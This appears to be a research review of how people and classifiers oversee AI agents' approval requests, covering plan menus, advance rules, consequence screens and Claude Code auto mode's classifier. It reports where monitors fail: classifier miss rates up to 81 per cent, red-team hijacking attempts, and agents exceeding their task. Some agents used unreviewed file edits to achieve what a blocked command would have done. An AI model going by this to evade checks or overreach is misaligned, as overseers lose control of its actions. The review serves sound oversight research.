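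In the last row, a harmful plan is ten standard deviations worse than the average sound one. Long menus become dangerous when such a plan is also unusually attractive, for example because it skips the slow safety checks and so appears to be the fastest. If harmful plans looked no better than the others, the overseer would pick one about 5 per cent of the time from a menu of any length, so the severity of the harm does not make long menus dangerous by itself.

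The most realistic case probably depends on the task. When a developer can easily test plans on a copy of the database, errors should be small and extra plans worth having. The less favourable assumptions are more plausible when the overseer has only the agent's descriptions.

### What a single plan hides

A menu of plans can help an overseer find a better one, and it can also reveal a plan's assumptions. A plan to take a service down for a night assumes that customers can manage without it until morning. An overseer who sees only that plan may never think about the assumption, but it is much harder to miss when another plan keeps the service up by running both databases. Agentic Path Maps found that seeing several analyses made reviewers rely less on an extreme one, though they had no tight deadline.

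Disagreement between two answers can also prompt people to read more carefully. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people to read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. People who read conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable but understood the information better. The benefit was greatest with two passages, and in a further analysis three passages reduced understanding. This may be a sign of overload from as few as three passages, but at least two of the three always gave the same answer in different words, and the repetition may simply have been tedious.

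*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thinking about a plan's assumptions helps people to review it. The 214 participants received an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks. Before they could accept the draft, some had to answer short questions about the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if one of its steps changed, some had to do both, and the rest did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance on the AI the most and did not increase mental effort, but people found the questions about changing a step more helpful.

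This supports part of the case for menus, since it suggests that overseers do better when they notice a plan's assumptions. It also suggests that a question about one plan might help them do this as well as a menu would, with less to read. A menu reveals an assumption only if the plans differ on it. If the agent wrongly believes that the old database has a recent backup, all of its plans may rely on that backup, in which case comparing them will not expose the mistake.

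### A developer and an operator

Chernev and colleagues found four conditions that make overload more likely among consumers. These conditions apply quite differently to a developer choosing among four ways to refactor a payment system (restructure its code without changing what it does) and to an operator who has seven seconds to choose an emergency manoeuvre for a drone, as in the experiment by Faas and colleagues.

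| Condition | Developer choosing a refactoring plan | Operator with seconds to act |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the choice set | High. One plan is quicker, another safer, another easier to maintain | Usually low. Only a few manoeuvres are possible, and one may be clearly best |
| Difficulty of the task | Moderate to high. The plans are long and colleagues may ask for reasons, but there is usually time | Very high, because of the deadline |
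| Uncertainty of preference | Often high. The developer may not know how much extra work tidier code is worth | Low. The operator wants to save the drone |
| Decision goal | Usually to get the task finished with little effort | To act in time |

The entries are inferences about typical cases. A developer with a strong view about how to organise the payment system would be much less prone to overload, and an operator facing an unfamiliar emergency would be more prone to it.

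By this comparison, the developer is more like the consumers who suffer from overload than the operator is. But the developer can also do more about it, by taking an hour to decide, asking for a revised plan or leaving the code alone. The most likely harm is that the developer accepts the recommended plan after a quick look. The closest measurement comes from the code editor, where 86 per cent of choices went to the top suggestion, but those suggestions were far shorter than plans.

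The evidence about the operator is more direct. In the drone experiment, having six actions instead of two was a disadvantage at first, but this nearly disappeared over nine rounds. Practice would probably help less if an agent wrote new plans for every emergency, because reading them could take up most of the seven seconds.

The four conditions also leave out a problem that both overseers share. A shopper who is unsure what they want can decide by thinking about their own tastes. The developer may know that payments must not go missing, and the operator that the drone must not crash, without knowing which plan will prevent it, and they can't find out by consulting their own preferences.

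## Which changes to the request help an overseer

How well overseers judge a plan depends heavily on what a request shows them and when it arrives. Designers can change both, and can also send some requests to another reviewer. Each remedy addresses a different cause of poor review, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

### Shorter menus of more distinct plans

An agent could write a dozen plans for moving the database, group those that take the same approach, and show one from each group. The developer would then compare three different approaches instead of reading four versions of each. If the developer can also open a group, they can read three summaries and the four full plans in that group instead of all twelve plans. The experiment in which nine analyses helped reviewers little more than three did gives weak support for showing a sample like this. However,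 the developer may miss a good plan if the agent groups the plans badly or picks a poor example of an approach.

Highlighting the differences between plans saves the overseer from searching for them. A small table could show how long each plan takes the service down and whether the developer can undo it. But the table would leave out whatever the plans have in common, such as reliance on a missing backup. It would help to state the plans' shared assumptions in a line above the menu, although the agent can list only those it has identified.

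### A recommendation and a second look

Marking one plan as recommended gives a busy overseer a place to start. If the agent's first choice is usually better than the overseer's hurried one, following it also improves the average result. The danger is that the overseer may also follow the recommendation when the agent is wrong.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) measured this danger in decisions about educational tutoring. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than a control group who saw none. Written reasons for the suggestions increased this over-reliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect.

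Explanations can also help. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, people judged plans more accurately when the AI explained them, and trusted the planner about as much as they did without explanations. Explaining a plan may help because it gives people something to check, whereas reasons for a judgement may only make it more persuasive. In the same study, letting the AI refine a plan tended to raise people's trust without making them better at judging it. Developers who ask for a revision therefore need to check it as carefully as the original plan.

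Showing the recommendation only after overseers have picked a plan themselves, which Mitchell and colleagues call pre-commitment, can weaken its influence. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance with related designs, such as making people choose whether to see the AI's suggestion, but such designs often make a system less pleasant to use. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested questions that prompt people to think about the AI's advice. The questions led people to follow good advice more often and bad advice less often, though they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. This extra effort seems reasonable for an occasional menu of plans, but it would soon become tiresome for every shell command.

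A separate check of the chosen plan lets the overseer compare the options quickly, then read the chosen one closely. In the earlier example, where the overseer had two minutes to read, adding this check made choosing from twelve plans safer than choosing from three without it. The evidence from real users is less encouraging. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found that agents' plans for everyday tasks could be "convincingly wrong", and that people who took part in the planning did not learn to trust good plans more than bad ones. Results did improve when their involvement fixed a faulty plan. A second check therefore helps if it reveals a fault to fix, and a trial run on a copy of the database is more likely to reveal one than rereading the agent's description.

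### Requests that wait

Letting a request wait until the overseer is ready removes the deadline, which should reduce reliance on the default. White and colleagues found that a default swayed people far more when they had two seconds to decide than when they had no time limit.

Waiting for an answer takes little time while the developer is at the keyboard, but much more overnight. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, whose agent worked from 10 pm until 5 am. If it had stopped at 11 pm to wait for an answer, it would have lost the remaining six hours. An agent can limit the loss by carrying on with work that does not depend on the answer. The same engineer had earlier built a prototype that approved about 90 per cent of actions automatically and sent the sensitive ones to a messaging service, where they waited for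 a person.

Whether the agent should stop by default depends on the risk, so a single default for every request is wasteful or unsafe. In an invented example, suppose an overnight stop wastes ten hours and a harmful action takes 500 hours to repair. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, letting a typical request through leads to an average of half an hour of repair work, so the agent should not stop. For a kind of request that is harmful one time in 20, the average is 25 hours, and the agent should stop.

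Stopping is dangerous when the agent has already put a system into a state that cannot safely last, such as the halted migration described earlier or a service it has taken down and not yet restarted. In the drone experiment, doing nothing meant a crash. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, if Claude Code is running with nobody to ask, it ends the process after its actions are repeatedly blocked. That prevents further harmful actions, but it would leave a migration incomplete.

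A better design is to ask the overseer, before such a sequence begins, to approve both the whole sequence and a fallback, such as returning all traffic to the old database. If a later request went unanswered, the agent would use the fallback instead of stopping where it was. The overseer has more to review at the start, and someone has to test the fallback before relying on it.

Yan suggests letting actions that are easy to undo go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels them. This suits cases where waiting would be worse than having to undo a mistake. Yan did not test the idea, and it is safe only if the system correctly identifies what it can undo.

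### Asking less often

The most direct way to shorten a long stream of approval requests is to ask only about actions that are hard to undo or that reach beyond the task, such as deleting live records or emailing customers. Practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues already make similar distinctions. Of these, 98.1 per cent were more willing to approve actions that only read data, while 69.2 per cent were less willing to let an agent delete files and 56.1 per cent would never give it administrator rights. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that requests state whether the user can reverse the action.

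Fewer requests should leave the overseer less tired, as the capacity model assumes, but they do not guarantee closer reading. In Yan's experiment, people who received ten requests refused no larger a share of the unwanted actions than people who received 18. The sorting can also go wrong. Deleting a temporary file is harmless, while a one-word edit to a settings file can open a server to the public.

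### Rules that users write in advance

Users can sort the actions themselves by setting rules before the agent starts. Yan's August 2026 experiment compared this with the two arrangements described earlier, in which people either reviewed every action or saw only those a model passed on. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, and Yan calls these overreach.

A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

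| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20 percentage points compared with approving each action (uncertainty range 8 to 32) and 14.5 points compared with the model (3 to 26). Only the first gap remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time either, though they only need to be written once and might save time over a longer period. In every group, nearly all the actions the task required still went ahead.

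In the group with rules, 148 overreach actions went ahead. Users approved 133 of them when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. "Never" rules blocked another 31 overreach actions, but they also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

If the people who wrote rules had approved overreach requests at the same rate as people who reviewed every action, about 61 per cent of the overreach would have been blocked, slightly more than the second group blocked. The rules were therefore not especially weak, but their writers were more willing to approve the requests they received.

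The approval rate may be high partly because people who chose "never" for a category saw no requests of that kind, which left a more permissive group to answer them. But this cannot explain why people blocked less overreach overall, since that figure includes everything their "never" rules stopped. Writing rules may have made people feel that they were already protected, though Yan's experiment cannot show whether it did.

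People also approved some actions they had earlier said an agent should never take. Before the simulated day, participants said how they wanted an agent to handle particular actions. In 56 cases, a participant said the agent should never take an action, then set a rule that made the agent ask them for approval. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

Yan added participants to the group with rules after the first round of recruitment, so not everyone was randomly assigned among all three groups. But the gaps were slightly larger, at 25 and 19 points, among the 94 people from the first round. A more serious limitation is that nobody's money or messages were at risk.

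Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision. Every private-information action in the simulation was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without hindering the task. Participants could not have known that, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". Narrower rules might be easier to commit to, such as allowing messages to one colleague but not to strangers. Yan suggests that a system could propose such a rule after a user has repeatedly approved similar requests. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than stable preferences. The system would therefore have to present the rule as a question that the user actually reads, because accepting it without reading would make careless approvals permanent.

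Rules also need software that recognises which actions they cover. Yan separately tested a model that sorted tools into categories by their descriptions. With a simulated "never" rule, it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that the rule should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Sending its uncertain cases to the user cut the missed tools to 11 per cent but raised the wrongly stopped ones to 7 per cent. The user study avoided these errors by fixing the category of every action beforehand.

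### Showing what an action will do

More time or rest doesn't help an overseer if the request leaves out the important facts. The experiment that Hossain and colleagues reported in November 2026 compared four versions of the approval screen, with 20 volunteers using each. It included the request to send a file to an auditor.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time (seconds) | Workload score |
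|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 | 27 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 | 32 |
| The details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 | 44 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 | 43 |

The last screen shows the user's rule word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. Below is the combined effect in a sentence or two: the file came from raw invoice rows, so sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The screen does not include a verdict on whether this breaks the rule, but the reviewer can open the records behind each statement.

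Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Arranging the facts around the consequence cut unsafe approvals by an estimated 8 points more, with an uncertainty range from a 20-point fall to a 4-point rise. People also decided about five seconds faster with this arrangement than with the log. It did not help when the problem depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such unsafe actions with either screen.

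The screen that shows consequences works better than a short description but takes about twice as long to review, so 100 requests would take 55 minutes instead of 27. Showing consequences is therefore most useful when the agent also asks less often. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which probably made people read more closely than they would at work.

The stated consequence can also be wrong. A monitoring program would produce it by tracing where each file came from, and in a separate test the program detected 107 of 120 violations. When it misses one, the reviewer sees a clear, reassuring screen. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people notice a mistaken statement, but they recommend testing this.

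They also let the program block actions without asking anyone. With one AI model, the agent did something unauthorised in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52. With another, it did so in 7, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. But when the program had incomplete records of what the agent had done, the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell to 76.7 per cent, because the program blocked whatever it could not trace.

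An overseer can't predict some consequences from the command alone because they depend on other files. For example, a standard command for clearing out old build files may delete only those files in one project but also source code in another.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that reviews an agent's command after running it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records what changes. A separate AI model then compares a short report of the effects with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

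Of 682 tasks that could lead to harm, 6.7 per cent ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 per cent with six existing systems. Of 102 tasks involving a seemingly ordinary tool that destroys a file, 7.8 per cent ended in harm with Caper, compared with 35.3 to 94.1 per cent with the other systems. Caper wrongly blocked about 1 per cent of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools, so its lower rates of harm were not simply the result of refusing more.

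No person reviewed anything in these tests, but an overseer could read the same kind of report. The method works only for effects that stay inside the workspace. After the agent emails a customer, nobody can restore the customer's inbox from a snapshot, and the agent cannot fully rehearse a command that must change the live database without connecting to it.

### Handing routine approval to a classifier

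The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action.

A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flags. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff, the second check cut wrongful blocks from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But it also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, the miss rate rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

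The experiment with 1,053 testers is the most direct comparison with human review, but Anthropic also compared real sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm, meaning harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request from the user in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The rate was higher in the manually approved sessions at every level of severity.

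This is consistent with auto mode being safer, but users chose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and one of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed switches out of auto mode for such changes. Manually approved sessions may therefore contain more chances to cause serious damage, even if the review is just as good.

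Comparing harm rates only among flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of them involve serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 24. If the systems also flag 357 harmless manual sessions and 976 harmless auto mode sessions, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6.3 per cent in manual mode and 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Anthropic does not report how often its systems flag sessions in each mode.

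The comparison could also understate the benefit if auto mode sessions are longer, because each would contain more actions that might go wrong. Anthropic could resolve this by randomly assigning willing users to one mode for a month and checking a random sample of all their sessions.

### Why the classifier's miss rate varies so much

The miss rates in the main tests of auto mode range from 5.7 to 81 per cent.

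| Test | Dangerous actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's artificial data leaks | 1,000 generated attempts to send out sensitive data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic's experiment with testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research, before and after changes to the classifier | Artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses | 12%, then 7% |
| Anthropic's internal cases | 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | 17% |
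| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier reviewed | Actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | The same tasks, including file edits it never reviewed | 81.0% |

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. This suggests the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. Anthropic cautions that 7 per cent is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

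Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, tried to hijack the agent through material it read, and no attempt succeeded in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's recent models, so this test is much better evidence about the models than about the classifier.

The highest figures come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 128 requests for work such as managing servers. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the target, extent or risk unclear. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decisions with what each user had authorised.

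Ambiguity probably explains most of the difference. Anthropic examined its classifier's misses and found that it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up old code branches may or may not cover the shared copies on a server. Tests made up entirely of such cases should produce far more misses. They also produced more wrongful blocks, at 31.9 per cent.

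Gaps in coverage explain a smaller part of the misses. Auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project without the classifier's review, and such edits made up 36.8 per cent of the actions. Agents sometimes used them to do what a blocked or unavailable command would have done. But the classifier also missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous actions it did review. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure of 17 per cent to a different workload and do not treat it as a contradiction. They published in April 2026, before Anthropic announced its changes to the classifier, so the current version may do better.

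The classifier's overall miss rate depends on how many of the dangers are ambiguous. If it misses 11 per cent of clear dangers and 81 per cent of ambiguous ones, it misses 18 per cent overall when one danger in ten is ambiguous, and 46 per cent when half are. Overseers can improve the odds of catching a danger by saying exactly what the agent may change. They can also keep certain decisions for themselves. A manager at Garner Health told Vorwerck that he had set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. His is a satisfied customer's account on the vendor's website, so it illustrates a sensible division of work but does not show how well it performs.

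### Breaks, planted errors and separate roles

Employers can also change the conditions in which people review requests. Mitchell and colleagues collected many such measures from earlier research and added a few of their own, but tested none of them.

| Measure | How it should help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | People are less drawn to the agent's answer | Related designs reduced over-reliance on AI advice |
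| Questions at important moments | People think about what an approval assumes | Tested with AI advice and AI-written plans, with some benefit |
| Planted errors | Missed errors reveal poor review | Anthropic's experiment used one to measure people, not to help them |
| Breaks, rotation and shifts | People review while they are fresh | Based on research into other work, with no test on agent approvals |
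| Separate roles and better incentives | Reviewers do not gain by approving | No test on agent approvals |
| Tracking whether reviewers seek more information as stakes rise | A fall may show fading attention | New proposal, untested |
| Tracking whether an agent's style changes as reviewers tire | It may reveal an agent adapting to weak review | New proposal, untested |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotation, separate roles and planted errors have an advantage over better screens because they do not depend on the overseer's judgement at that moment. A tired overseer may not notice that they have stopped reading, but a schedule can still require them to take a break.

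Breaks can restore only what tiredness has taken away, however. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about five dangerous commands in six.

Planted errors might do more, because they give overseers feedback that ordinary approvals lack. Someone who learns that they have just approved a fake deletion has a reason to read the next request. Planting errors would also make harmful-looking requests more common, and people seem to look harder when they expect to find some. Nobody has shown that planted errors work with agents. Measuring one person's catch rate is also slow. With 20 planted requests and a true catch rate of 17 per cent, the measured rate would typically be off by about 8 percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to perform well on the measure without reviewing better.

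A developer who wants a migration finished has a conflict of interest when approving its steps. Approval could instead go to a colleague with no stake in the deadline, who may find it easier to refuse. But that colleague knows less about the task and has their own work to do, so this is practical for the few steps that could destroy customer records, but not for every command.
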